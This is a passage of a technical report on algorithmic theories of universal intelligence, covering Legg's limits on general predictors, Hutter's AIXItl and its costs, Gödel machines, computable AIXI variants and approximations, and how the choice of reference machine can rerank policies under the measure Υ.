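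So the claim about noise is right for these lengths, if "noise" means that the source code cannot be produced by a much shorter program. This property is common, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits. A typical incompressible string is useless as a program.

Incompressibility also does not make a program unintelligible. A near-optimal program of the kind described above consists of readable search code followed by the binary digits of the highest Υ. These digits are as incompressible as those of Chaitin's constant, up to a fixed number of bits, because the mixture contains an environment whose value is Chaitin's constant whatever the agent does. With enough digits, nearly the whole program looks like noise, but we still know how it works and what each stored digit means. The best program might work quite differently, but its incompressibility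 alone would not show that nobody could understand it.

*Heresies* also uses the claim to explain why trained neural networks are so complicated when the algorithms that train them are simple. The compression argument does not support this explanation, because it applies to the shortest program with a given score, which ordinary training does not search for.

On real hardware the argument has a further gap, because decompression takes time. Suppose the machine must act once per cycle, and the best program contains a large table of results that a short formula could reproduce. Replacing the table with the formula shortens the program but may make it miss its deadlines. If decompressing the table takes ten cycles and the agent receives no reward in the meantime, it loses up to 40% of the total value at a discount factor of 0.95. The better program therefore keeps the table, which makes its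 source code highly compressible. The same can happen if the machine lacks the memory to hold both the compressed and decompressed versions.

Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, under which some problems have no fastest program because every program that solves them has a much faster alternative. A commenter on his essay explains that the faster programs in the proof store answers that the slower ones compute, including facts about which programs never halt. Such facts can be incompressible, like the digits of Chaitin's constant. But a stored table of square roots only saves time, since a short program can regenerate it.

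When running time is limited, it follows only that a program is not the best if a compressed version could be unpacked without missing a deadline or running out of memory, and the space saved could be used to raise its score. How much the best source code looks like noise therefore depends on whether the machine is shorter of space or of time. *Heresies* makes its claim about fixed hardware, where both are limited, but the proof works only if time is unlimited.

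## Legg's theorems: powerful predictors are complex and cannot be proved powerful

A program that stores only seven bits beyond its fixed code can score within 0.01 of AIXI. In a 2006 paper on prediction, Legg proved that a very general learning program must be long, and that beyond some level of generality, no proof can confirm that a given program is that general. His theorems are compatible with the seven-bit result because they use a different standard of success.

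Legg started from Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that Hutter extended to action in AIXI. It averages the forecasts of all computable explanations of the data, giving simple ones more weight. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) states its main guarantee. If the true explanation has weight w, the total expected error over an endless future is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w, where the error is a standard distance between predicted and true probabilities. For an explanation of 1,000 bits, the limit is about 693. But no program can compute Solomonoff induction, and practical predictors, such as those based on Lempel-Ziv compression, learn some kinds of pattern and miss others. Legg asked whether a short program could be nearly as general as Solomonoff induction.

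### Learning a sequence

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that takes any finite string of bits, always halts, and outputs a guess at the next bit. It learns an infinite sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, even if nobody can tell which error is the last. Time, memory and data are unlimited. Legg considers only computable sequences. A sequence is computable if some program prints it bit by bit forever, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such program.

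Every computable sequence has a predictor that learns it, since a predictor can contain the program that prints the sequence and ignore the data. Short predictors can also learn very complex sequences. If a million random bits are followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 makes at most a million errors. If a long random block repeats forever, a short program that checks for repetition will learn the sequence. So it seems possible for one short predictor to learn every sequence up to some high complexity.

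### The sequence a predictor always gets wrong

Legg rules this out with a diagonal construction, like the one for the halting problem. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat is wrong about every bit of the very simple sequence 101010…. A predictor that also recognises alternation avoids this failure but fails on another sequence. For any predictor p, a program can start with the empty string and repeatedly run p on the bits printed so far, printing the opposite of p's guess each time. Since p always halts, this program prints an infinite sequence, and p gets every bit wrong. The program consists of p and a fixed loop of c bits, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than p.

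Random guessing does not help the predictor much. The program can estimate which bit the predictor is less likely to guess and print it, so the predictor is right about half the time at best.

If p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, the sequence it always gets wrong must have a complexity above n. Since that complexity is at most the length of p plus c, p must be longer than n − c bits. For example, if c is 200, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 5,000 must be longer than 4,800 bits. Legg notes that the same argument works if complexity also counts time or memory, because flipping a bit takes almost none of either.

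About n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus fixed code, are enough to eventually predict any sequence generated by a program of at most n bits. The predictor from the previous section does this by storing how many programs of at most n bits never stop producing output. Among the programs that have produced enough output, it uses the first, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. Once the data are long enough, every program that eventually stops producing output has been excluded. Each remaining wrong program is excluded at its first mismatch, so from some point on every prediction is correct. For n = 5,000, the stored number takes about 5,026 bits.

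Even a single sequence can require a long predictor. For every n, Legg finds a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits learns. He constructs a combined predictor that stores the number of predictors shorter than n bits, uses this number to identify them, and always copies the one with the fewest errors so far. He then takes the sequence that this combined predictor always gets wrong, so at each step the short predictor with the fewest errors makes another error. If any short predictor's error count stopped rising, it would eventually be the lowest, and that predictor would then err again. Every short predictor therefore makes infinitely many errors.

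### Only slow sequences need long predictors

The sequences that require long predictors all take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. Given n bits, this predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then finds the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data and continues for at least one more bit, and it predicts that next bit. A program that leads to a wrong prediction no longer matches the data, so it is never used again. Once the right program is among those considered, only the finitely many programs ahead of it in the order can cause errors. The predictor's length does not depend on the length of the right program, which may be millions of bits.

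A predictor with any other computable limit in place of 2ⁿ, such as 2^(2ⁿ), also has a simple sequence that it always gets wrong. To compute the nth bit of that sequence, the program from the diagonal construction has to run the predictor. With the 2ⁿ limit, the predictor runs about 2ⁿ programs for 2ⁿ steps each, which takes about 4ⁿ steps and exceeds the limit. Raising the limit makes the predictor slower, so the sequence it gets wrong also takes longer to compute.

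A converse also holds. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* presents a 1972 theorem by Jānis Bārzdiņš that, for any given predictor, a single program can list a family of sequences that includes every sequence the predictor learns. The predictor's guesses on a learned sequence are all correct after some point, so the sequence is a finite string followed by those guesses. The longest time the predictor takes on any string of up to n bits is computable, so one computable time limit covers all the sequences it learns, apart from finitely many early bits of each. More general predictors allow for slower computations. Learning every sequence of complexity up to n requires a limit high enough for the slowest of them, and specifying such a limit takes about n bits.

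These results assume that the predictor answers every input. Belot also describes a machine, due to Karlis Podnieks, that may give no answer on some inputs. After n bits of data, it runs roughly the first log₂ n programs on a fixed list and waits for one that reproduces the data and supplies another bit. A program that causes an error is never used again, so the machine makes at most about 20 wrong guesses in the first million bits. On every computable sequence, its share of wrong or missing guesses tends to zero. The diagonal construction fails here because a program designed to print the opposite of every guess would eventually wait forever for the next guess. No machine, including this one, learns every computable sequence in Legg's stricter sense. An agent's program that gave no answer on some input could not be Q*(n).

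Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* compares Legg's time limit with Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations, which 2ⁿ exceeds once n is above 400. Hibbard concludes that Legg's short predictor can learn any sequence our universe can generate, and that for physical purposes it counts as an elegant universal predictor. But the predictor is only guaranteed to learn a sequence eventually. That guarantees nothing about a finite stretch of data, which is all a physical process ever supplies. The predictor is also far too slow, as Hibbard acknowledges. With 400 bits of data, it would need up to about 10²⁴¹ steps. He leaves open whether a predictor that could run in our universe could learn everything our universe can generate.

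### Why proofs run out

Legg's last theorem follows the pattern of a result by Gregory Chaitin about formal systems. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can list one by one. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains that if such a system proves only true statements, it cannot prove that any particular string is much more complex than the system itself.

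Legg applies this to statements of the form "program p learns every sequence of complexity at most n". For a given n, a search program can go through all the system's proofs until it finds one of such a statement, then print p. The search program contains the axioms, some fixed code and n. If the axioms and code take 800 bits and n takes 2 log₂ n bits, any p it prints has complexity at most 800 + 2 log₂ n. But a predictor this general must have complexity above n − c. With c = 150, the two bounds contradict each other for every n from 970 onwards, so the search never succeeds for those n.

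For every larger n, then, predictors of the required kind exist, but the system cannot prove that any particular program is one. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, but does not show a calculation. He requires only that the system be consistent. That is enough if the system can also prove his lower bound on the length of predictors, because proving a false statement about p would then lead to a contradiction.

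The theorem does not rule out understanding such a predictor. For n = 5,000, we can describe a finite list of programs that differ only in the stored number, and prove that the one with the right number learns every sequence of complexity up to 5,000, but we cannot prove which number is right. We can also prove that the predictor with the 2ⁿ time limit learns every sequence within that limit, and we can prove the same for many much higher limits. The theorem applies when the class of sequences is limited only by program length, not by running time.

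Legg argues that the development of very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental, because the theory would be too complex to analyse. But experiments cannot replace the missing proofs, because no finite test can distinguish a predictor that has made its last error from one that will make another later.

### From predictors to agents

Legg extends his conclusions to reinforcement learners, agents that learn from rewards, because he reasons that they must predict, explicitly or implicitly, which actions will bring reward. The extension is exact for environments that give a reward of 1 for guessing the next bit of a sequence and then reveal the bit. Such an environment is only a fixed number of bits more complex than the sequence, so a policy that eventually chooses the best action in every environment of complexity up to n needs a program of about n bits or more. For large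 n, a fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular program computes such a policy.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, apply the diagonal construction directly to agents. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that rewards only actions the policy would not take, as in the proof that AIXI is not computable. The policy earns nothing, although a reward of 1 was available in every cycle. So no computable policy approaches the best possible value in every deterministic computable environment, even on average over time.

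Acting also involves a difficulty that prediction does not. Solomonoff induction, though incomputable, succeeds on every computable sequence. For agents, Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the discount is computable, no policy, computable or not, achieves a value that converges to the optimum in every deterministic computable environment. Suppose pressing "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing "down" gives nothing. An agent that does well here must eventually stop trying long runs of "down". It then never discovers if it is in an otherwise identical environment where a long enough run of "down" late in its life would unlock a reward of 1 per cycle. If only the average over time has to converge, some incomputable policy succeeds when the discount factor is constant, but for certain other discounts no policy does.

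### What carries over to Υ

Legg's standard is whether a program eventually succeeds in every environment of a class. Υ is a weighted average in which early rewards and simple environments count most. A program can therefore do very well by one standard and badly by the other.

The program with seven stored bits follows a finite table and then repeats one action forever. By Legg's standard, it learns only sequences that end by repeating one bit forever, so it is no better than a predictor that always guesses the same bit. Conversely, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 5,000 could start by guessing 0 a million times, whatever its input. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after that point carry almost no weight, so as an agent it scores almost the same as a program that always guesses 0.

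The diagonal construction applies to the environments in Υ, but it may lower an agent's score very little. For a 1,000-bit program, it gives an environment of at most about 1,000 bits in which the program gets no reward, though the maximum was available. An environment of that complexity has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. AIXI may also do badly there, so the program's shortfall relative to AIXI can be even smaller.

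In his thesis, Legg considered whether a theorem might cap the Υ of computable agents. He knew of no such theorem and thought a cap would suggest that his definition of intelligence was too broad. Leike and Hutter later proved that computable policies come arbitrarily close to the maximum, so no lower cap exists. Program length also matters much less for Υ. Coming within one millionth of the maximum takes at most 20 stored bits beyond the fixed code, while Legg's standard requires about one more bit of program for each extra bit of complexity in the sequences to be learned.

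Like the stored count in Legg's predictor, the stored digits of the highest Υ determine how long the program waits for slow environments to produce their output. Legg's proof-search argument also applies to these digits. They are incompressible, so a formal system that proves only true statements can prove only finitely many of them. However, there is no general threshold like Legg's 1,000 for proving that a program scores close to the maximum, because a short proof is enough on a reference machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to one easy environment.

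### Limiting both sides

Legg considered how to change the problem so that short, general predictors become possible. Limiting only the time for generating sequences makes learning in the limit trivial, because the short predictor described above then succeeds. Limiting the generator's memory has the same effect, because it also limits the generator's time. He concluded that perhaps the reasonable course was to restrict both the generators and the predictors and to consider how quickly a predictor learns, but he expected this to be much harder to analyse.

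Hibbard treats prediction as a game between two programs, a predictor and an evader. In each round, both choose a bit after seeing the other's earlier choices, and the predictor wins if the bits match. He proves that for any computable time limit, some predictor eventually wins every round against each evader that stays within the limit. Flipping that predictor's bits gives an evader that eventually wins every round against each predictor within the limit. The winner needs far more computing than the limit allows its opponents, because it simulates them all. Hibbard also ran experiments with simple players that used lookup tables, in which winning enlarged a player's table and losing shrank it. One player usually ended up with all the resources, unless both made random choices often enough.

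Hibbard later based a measure of intelligence on this game. The measure's central idea is to rate a predictor by how fast the running times of the competitors it defeats can grow. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separate this idea from Hibbard's particular scale, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

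## AIXItl: an explicit program with limits on time and length

A short program can come close to the highest Υ if it is given the first few digits of that number, but in general nobody can supply them. Marcus Hutter's AIXItl doesn't need those digits, and anyone could write it down today. It chooses among all programs that have at most l bits of code, take at most t computing steps per cycle, and come with a proof of at most L bits that they never overstate their expected reward.

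In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter first tries a simpler approach, keeping AIXI's calculation but admitting only environments whose programs obey limits on length and time. The result is computable but still has to look ahead through every possible future. At chess, this guarantees only that it beats players who search every line by brute force, and such players are very poor if they have to move in reasonable time. Hutter had already noted in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) that limiting the mixture of environments works for predicting sequences but fails for agents. AIXItl therefore limits the competing policies instead and judges them by the full mixture ξ.

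### How AIXItl chooses an action

Each competing program reads the history and outputs an action and a number, its claim. The claim is meant to be a lower bound on the expected reward under ξ if the program chooses every action from now on. AIXItl uses claims because no program can compute that expected reward exactly. A program could win every time by outputting a huge claim, so AIXItl admits only programs whose claims provably never exceed their expected reward.

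Once someone has fixed l, t, L and a formal system for the proofs, AIXItl works as follows:

1. It writes out all 2^L strings of L bits and checks whether each is a proof that some program never overstates its expected reward. It keeps the programs for which it finds such a proof.
2. It discards the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If a program has not answered by then, its claim for that cycle is 0 and its action is arbitrary.
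4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

For some programs, it is easy to prove that they never overestimate their own value. For example, a program could simulate every environment of up to 20 bits for 1,000 steps, add up the weighted rewards that its policy collects in those that match the history, and count nothing for environments that have not responded by then. Since rewards are never negative, this sum cannot exceed the true value, which can be proved from the code alone.

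Longer simulations of more environments raise such claims towards the highest achievable value. If the highest claim is within 0.01 of that value, the chosen action's value is too, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. Hutter therefore expects AIXItl to behave like AIXI as all three limits grow. Wyeth and Hutter add that this convergence depends on the strength of the proof system. In general, nobody can tell when the limits are large enough.

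### What the theorem guarantees

Hutter's theorem covers any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof, at most L bits long, that it never overestimates its expected future reward. After every history, AIXItl acts on a reward estimate at least as high as that program's. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than each such program.

The theorem compares programs by the reward they claim rather than the reward they would earn. Suppose program A claims 0.30 and would earn 0.35, while program B claims 0.20 and would earn 0.60. AIXItl follows A because its claim is higher, even though B has the better policy.

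Switching between programs can also lose reward. Suppose program A would press left twice, which earns 0.5 in the second cycle, and correctly claims 0.5 at the start. In the second cycle, A still chooses left but cannot produce a justified claim above 0 within t steps. Another program now claims 0.1 for pressing right, so AIXItl switches to it and earns 0.1 instead of the 0.5 that A would have earned alone. The theorem still holds, since AIXItl never acted on a lower claim than A's, but it does not imply that AIXItl's Υ is at least as high as that of every rival it admits. Hutter's informal summary, that AIXItl solves AI problems if any computable solution exists, is therefore stronger than the theorem.

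The need for a provable claim excludes many good programs. A chess program built on a trained neural network may play very well without being able to calculate a lower bound on its weighted reward across all environments. It would have to output a claim of 0, and AIXItl would ignore it. Hutter doubts that complex programs can choose well without some sort of justification, but he concedes that they may not be able to turn that justification into a useful claim in reasonable time. AIXItl also excludes programs that never overstate their reward if the formal system cannot prove this, or if every proof is longer than L bits.

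A rival program must also be able to take over from a different program at any point. Hutter compares this to continuing another player's chess game, which is usually much harder than starting the next game.

### The cost of the contest

Checking one string of L bits takes on the order of L² steps, so the set-up takes on the order of L² × 2^L steps. After that, each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, because up to 2^l programs may each run for t steps.

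With l = 100 and t = 1 billion, AIXItl needs about 1.3 × 10³⁹ steps per cycle. A machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to choose one action. A 100-bit program is only as long as 12 or 13 characters of ordinary text, and each further bit doubles the time.

The set-up takes even longer, because Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they concern. With proof length limited to L = 1,000, the set-up takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, as many as in 10²⁶⁸ cycles of the contest. Hutter devised another algorithm that avoids the factor 2^l, but it needs even more one-off computation.

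His example of code-breaking shows how much AIXI's definition leaves out by ignoring computation time. In a common encryption method, the product of two large primes is public, and anyone who knows the primes can read the messages. AIXI needs very little experience to learn to decrypt the messages, because the product determines the primes and Υ does not count the time it takes to find them. AIXItl could also find the primes with a long enough set-up, but that set-up would be too long to be practical.

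### A world too slow to consider

AIXItl exceeds the time limit t on the programs it is compared with, since it needs up to 2^l times as many steps. It may well satisfy the length limit, because apart from some fixed code its program only has to specify l, t and L, which takes about 50 bits for the numbers above. Hutter would have preferred an agent that stays within t steps and is at least as intelligent as every other program within that limit, but he warns that such an agent may not exist.

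Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that such limits also stop a reasoner from considering any world that contains it. A reasoner that considers only environments that run for at most t steps per turn needs more than t steps per turn itself to work through them all. Any world that computes this reasoner must therefore also run for more than t steps per turn, so the reasoner gives that world zero probability. Raising t does not help, because the reasoner then takes longer too.

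Soares cites AIXItl as an example, but the argument fits Hutter's time-limited mixture better. AIXItl limits only the competing programs, and the full mixture ξ gives positive weight to computable worlds that contain AIXItl. A weaker form of the problem remains, because no competitor can simulate such a world in t steps. A competitor that bases its claim on simulations would therefore leave out any reward from that world. A competitor that could prove something about the world without simulating it might do better. Soares likewise concludes that an agent inside its environment must reason about things it cannot compute.

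Giving an environment zero probability does no harm if some faster environment produces the same percepts. In Hutter's setting, the environment receives the agent's actions as input, so it does not have to compute them. The exclusion matters when percepts depend on the agent's own computation, such as how long it takes.

AIXI does not consider worlds that contain other AIXI agents, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes. This is called the "grain of truth" problem. One remedy is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and answers at random where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle can consider worlds containing agents like itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that one such oracle is limit computable.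 A randomised program can therefore approximate the actions of an AIXI that uses this oracle ever more closely.

### Gödel machines

AIXItl's set-up and contest are fixed, so nothing it learns can speed them up. In the LessWrong discussion *failures of an embodied aixi*, one contributor considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code but objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Another replies that it would still be AIXItl for the first step, but would probably replace itself with something useless because it starts without a good model of self-modification.

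*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that starts with such a model. Its initial program contains an ordinary policy and a proof searcher, and its axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, the rewards and whatever is known about the environment. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite of the program now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. If it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

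Utility is the expected sum of rewards from the current moment to the end of the machine's life. Time passes with every step of the hardware, so searching for proofs uses time in which the machine could earn rewards. Suppose the machine starts with AIXItl as its policy, in a world where it earns a reward whenever it presses a lever. AIXItl would first complete its set-up. With L = 1,000 and 10¹⁸ steps a second, this would take more than 10²⁸¹ years, during which the machine would earn no reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that it is better to stop the set-up and start pressing the lever. Hutter's theorem does not count this loss because the set-up time is a constant.

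Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is the best choice available, given the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The alternative to a rewrite is to leave the program alone, which includes continuing to search, so a proof that the rewrite is better also covers the alternatives the searcher might find later. But the machine ignores improvements that it cannot prove in time, and it may never find a proof, in which case it keeps its initial policy, however poor. The guarantee therefore gives no minimum score on Υ.

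Recent systems named after the Gödel machine do not require proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and keeps an archive of agents from which further versions branch off. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides this kind of search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. Good test results are much easier to obtain than proofs, but they do not establish that a change will help outside those tests.

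### Environments that always respond

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) makes AIXI's calculation computable by changing the language that describes the environments. In some programming languages, such as typed lambda calculi, every program halts. If all environments are written in one of these, the agent never has to wait forever for one to finish, and it needs no limit on their length. It can run the environments in order of length until the total weight of the rest is too small to matter. With a finite planning horizon, it can therefore calculate the value of every action to any desired precision.

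Ties are still a problem, as they are for AIXI, so Katayama lowers the weight of each environment by a random proportion of at most one part in 2⁶⁴. With probability 1, a program can then always determine the best action. He calls the resulting agent UCAI, for Unlimited Computable AI.

UCAI is an explicit program that chooses optimally under a measure like Υ, provided the measure includes only environments written in a language whose programs all halt. This does not contradict the proof that AIXI is incomputable, because that proof relies on an environment containing a copy of the agent. Such a language cannot express an interpreter for all its own programs, and UCAI needs one. A world that computed UCAI step by step would therefore fall outside the class of environments UCAI considers, so Soares's problem arises even without a time limit.

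Katayama considers the restriction harmless, because a real environment can spread an arbitrarily long computation over many cycles instead of finishing it before its next response. His claim that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl depends on treating AIXItl, as Soares does, as an agent that limits its environments. UCAI has no fixed bound on its running time, but at a deadline it can choose among the actions that look best at the precision it has reached.

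### Approximations that run

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) describes the first well-known approximation that ran on an ordinary computer. It leaves out most of the environments that AIXI considers, because it replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. The mixture gives simpler trees more weight, and a fast algorithm computes it exactly. To choose an action, the agent simulates a few hundred or thousand random futures and explores the promising ones further.

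The agent came close to optimal play in eight small games, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a three-card version of poker. In the poker game, it reached roughly the best possible average, 1/18 of a point per cycle, after 5 million cycles. Choosing one action took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds. In a version of Pacman with about 10⁶⁰ states, where the agent saw only its surroundings, it learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

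These games hardly tested planning. A much simpler planner that used the same predictions scored within 0.03 points per cycle of the full agent in six of the eight games. The agent's trees also covered at most the last 96 bits, and it cannot learn patterns that depend on anything earlier, so its results are weak evidence of its Υ.

The computable agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, published in February 2026, uses the same kind of trees but predicts its own future reward for each possible action instead of simulating the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction. In three of the games from 2009, it earned more reward than Monte Carlo AIXI in the same computing time. The comparison favoured the faster agent, since Monte Carlo AIXI simulated only 40 futures per action in one game, compared with 500 originally. With far more computing, Monte Carlo AIXI can play these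 games optimally.

Another route is to train a neural network to imitate the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies how imperfect imitation affects prediction, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to agents. Let η be the network's average excess error in training, in bits per episode, and let κ be the largest factor by which the agent visits any situation more often than the training policy did. The extra prediction error in an environment of complexity K can be of order κ × η × 2^K. Each cycle can contribute at most 2 to this error. With η = 0.001 and κ = 10, the total is about 10 for an environment of 10 bits and about 10,000 for one of 20 bits. The error can be this large because mistakes confined to rare environments hardly affect the training average.

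The same rare environments have little weight in Υ. For a policy with a finite lifetime and a total reward between 0 and 1, Suwandi's results imply that the network's estimate of the policy's value in the mixture is off by at most √(κη ln 2 / 2), or about 0.06 with these numbers. If this limit holds for both AIXI's policy and the policy with the highest estimate, the second policy scores at most about 0.12 below AIXI. But planning tends to favour situations where the model is too optimistic, and if training never covered them, κ is infinite. Suwandi then adds the probability of entering such situations to the possible error. A low training loss also doesn't show that η is small, because η measures the distance from the ideal mixture, whose own loss nobody can calculate exactly.

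## Changing the reference machine so that a chosen program scores near the top

Every score so far depends on a reference machine, which sets the weights of the environments. Legg and Hutter allow any universal machine, though they caution that the choice can affect how agents rank. The reference machine is separate from the machine that runs the agent, so changing it changes the scores of the n-bit programs but not the programs or their policies. A suitable choice of reference machine can put almost any program near the top.

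### Giving one environment nearly all the weight

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how to build a reference machine around any chosen environment μ. The new machine computes μ when it receives the one-bit program "1". It runs an ordinary program only if n + 1 zeros come first, and it never halts on anything else. μ now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2. All other environments need n + 1 extra bits, so together they weigh less than 2^(−n). The machine is still universal, because it can run everything an ordinary machine can.

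With n = 10, a policy's Υ is half its value in μ plus less than 0.001. If μ is chess against a fixed opponent, Υ depends almost entirely on how well the policy plays that opponent. Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter rank below a crude learner, could then score close to 1/2 and the learner close to 0. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* suggests that this may be an advantage, since anyone who wants to measure chess ability can choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs.

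AIXI can lose its top rank in the same way. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a finite table of AIXI's possible actions in the first n cycles. The environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 in each of those cycles and gives another agent a reward of 1. On a reference machine built around this environment, the other agent can outscore the AIXI designed for the original machine.

### Heaven and hell

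Choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights, so Leike and Hutter work directly with the weights. In their example from an earlier section, one environment has weight 0.999 and the ordinary mixture ξ has the remaining 0.001. In that environment, starting with action α leads to heaven (a reward of 1 in every cycle) and starting with β leads to hell (a reward of 0 in every cycle).

A policy that starts with α scores more than 0.999, while one that starts with β can earn rewards only in ξ and scores less than 0.001. No policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999. (Policies here are deterministic. An agent that tossed a coin for its first action would score about a half.)

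An agent's actions after the first cycle can change its score by at most 0.001, so a longer program can gain almost nothing over "always α". An AIXI designed for ξ alone might start with β, and would then score below 0.001. If it starts with α, swapping the two actions gives another machine on which it fails.

### The dogmatic prior

An AIXI designed for the heaven-and-hell weights can usually tell from its first few rewards whether it is in that environment. If it isn't, it goes back to acting on ordinary weights. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does more lasting damage, because experience cannot correct it.

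The policy π can be any computable policy, such as always pressing the same button. While the agent acts as π would, the trap environment ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. Once the agent deviates, ν gives reward 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives ν weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2.

If ε is 0.01, the trap ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.005, so the probability of being in the trap is about 99%. This probability doesn't change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ predict the same percepts until the agent deviates. Deviating earns nothing in the trap and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected reward is below 0.01. AIXI with this prior therefore copies π for as long as π's expected future reward under ξ is above 0.01. Suppose the task is to predict bits and π gets only every third bit right, for an average reward of 1/3. AIXI still follows π, although random guessing would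 earn an average of 1/2.

The same weights also put π near the top. No policy earns more than π in the trap, since deviating only stops the rewards. Another policy can outscore π only by doing better in ξ, which has a weight of 0.005, so π scores within 0.005 of the maximum. This holds even if π is "do nothing", though the maximum may be low. If doing nothing has a value of 0.2 in ξ, it scores about 0.101 on the new scale, and no policy scores more than 0.105. A policy that deviates in the first cycle scores at most 0.005.

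An AIXI built for one machine can also score near the minimum on another. Computable policies come arbitrarily close to the lowest Υ as well as the highest, so let π be one that scores within 0.01 of the lowest. Even π always has a positive expected reward, because after any history the mixture still contains environments that give full reward whatever the agent does. Only finitely many histories can occur in the first 90 cycles, so one can set ε below the smallest of these expected rewards. With the resulting dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π for 90 cycles. At a discount factor of 0.95, the later cycles carry less than 0.01 of the total weight, so this AIXI scores within 0.02 of the lowest possible Υ on the original machine.

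For an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles, some reference machines make every policy equally good. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the indifference prior. Their machine reads the first m bits of each program as a mask and swaps the agent's two actions in every cycle where the mask has a 1. All masks have the same weight, so the two actions are always equally good. The construction works only for the chosen m, and policies can again differ in how well they do if the agent lives longer.

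### Why the invariance theorem does not help

Changing the reference machine also changes Kolmogorov complexity, but by at most a constant. If a translator of c bits lets one machine run another's programs, no object's complexity on the first machine exceeds its complexity on the second by more than c. This hardly matters for long strings, and it does limited harm to Solomonoff induction because c extra bits of complexity raise the bound on its total error by only a fixed amount.

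A difference of c bits in an environment's complexity can change its weight in Υ by a factor of up to 2^c. If complexities on two machines differ by at most 10 bits, a policy that scores 0.5 on one is guaranteed a score of only about 0.0005 on the other.

Much smaller differences can reverse a ranking. In the toy case at the start of the report, the generalist beats the specialist by 0.278 to 0.169. On a machine where the board game takes 2 bits instead of 5 and the single button takes 5 instead of 2, the specialist wins by 0.300 to 0.125, even though no complexity changes by more than 3 bits.

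Learning does not reliably correct bad weights either, because AIXI, unlike a predictor, may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. The agent BayesExp explores more, and its average performance approaches the optimum on every reference machine. To do this, it must take exploratory actions that it has good reason to consider extremely harmful or dangerous.

According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory usually prove only what holds for every universal machine. By that standard, Υ could not rank any two policies that ever behave differently. Suppose two policies act alike up to some point and then choose different actions. Leike and Hutter describe a computable environment that replays the shared history and then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes the first policy's action, and 0 for ever otherwise.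 Hibbard's construction turns this environment into a machine on which the first policy scores higher, and the second policy scores higher on a similar machine.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, which does not depend on the reference machine. But the property does not set AIXI apart, because every policy is favoured by some environments like the one above and is therefore Pareto optimal too.

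### Looking for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs look contrived, so an obvious remedy is to require a simple one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* used a machine based on BF, a minimal programming language, and got sensible results. It was the first machine the researchers tried, and small modifications did not change the results qualitatively. They acknowledged that this was a single data point.

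One could make "simple" precise by requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the translators' length for their constructions. Running the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes at most about log₂(1/ε) bits, or 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine on the standard one takes at most some fixed code plus a description of π and ε. A limit on translator length would therefore exclude machines that are dogmatic about complicated policies, but a machine that is dogmatic about "do nothing" might well pass, because that policy has a very short description. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

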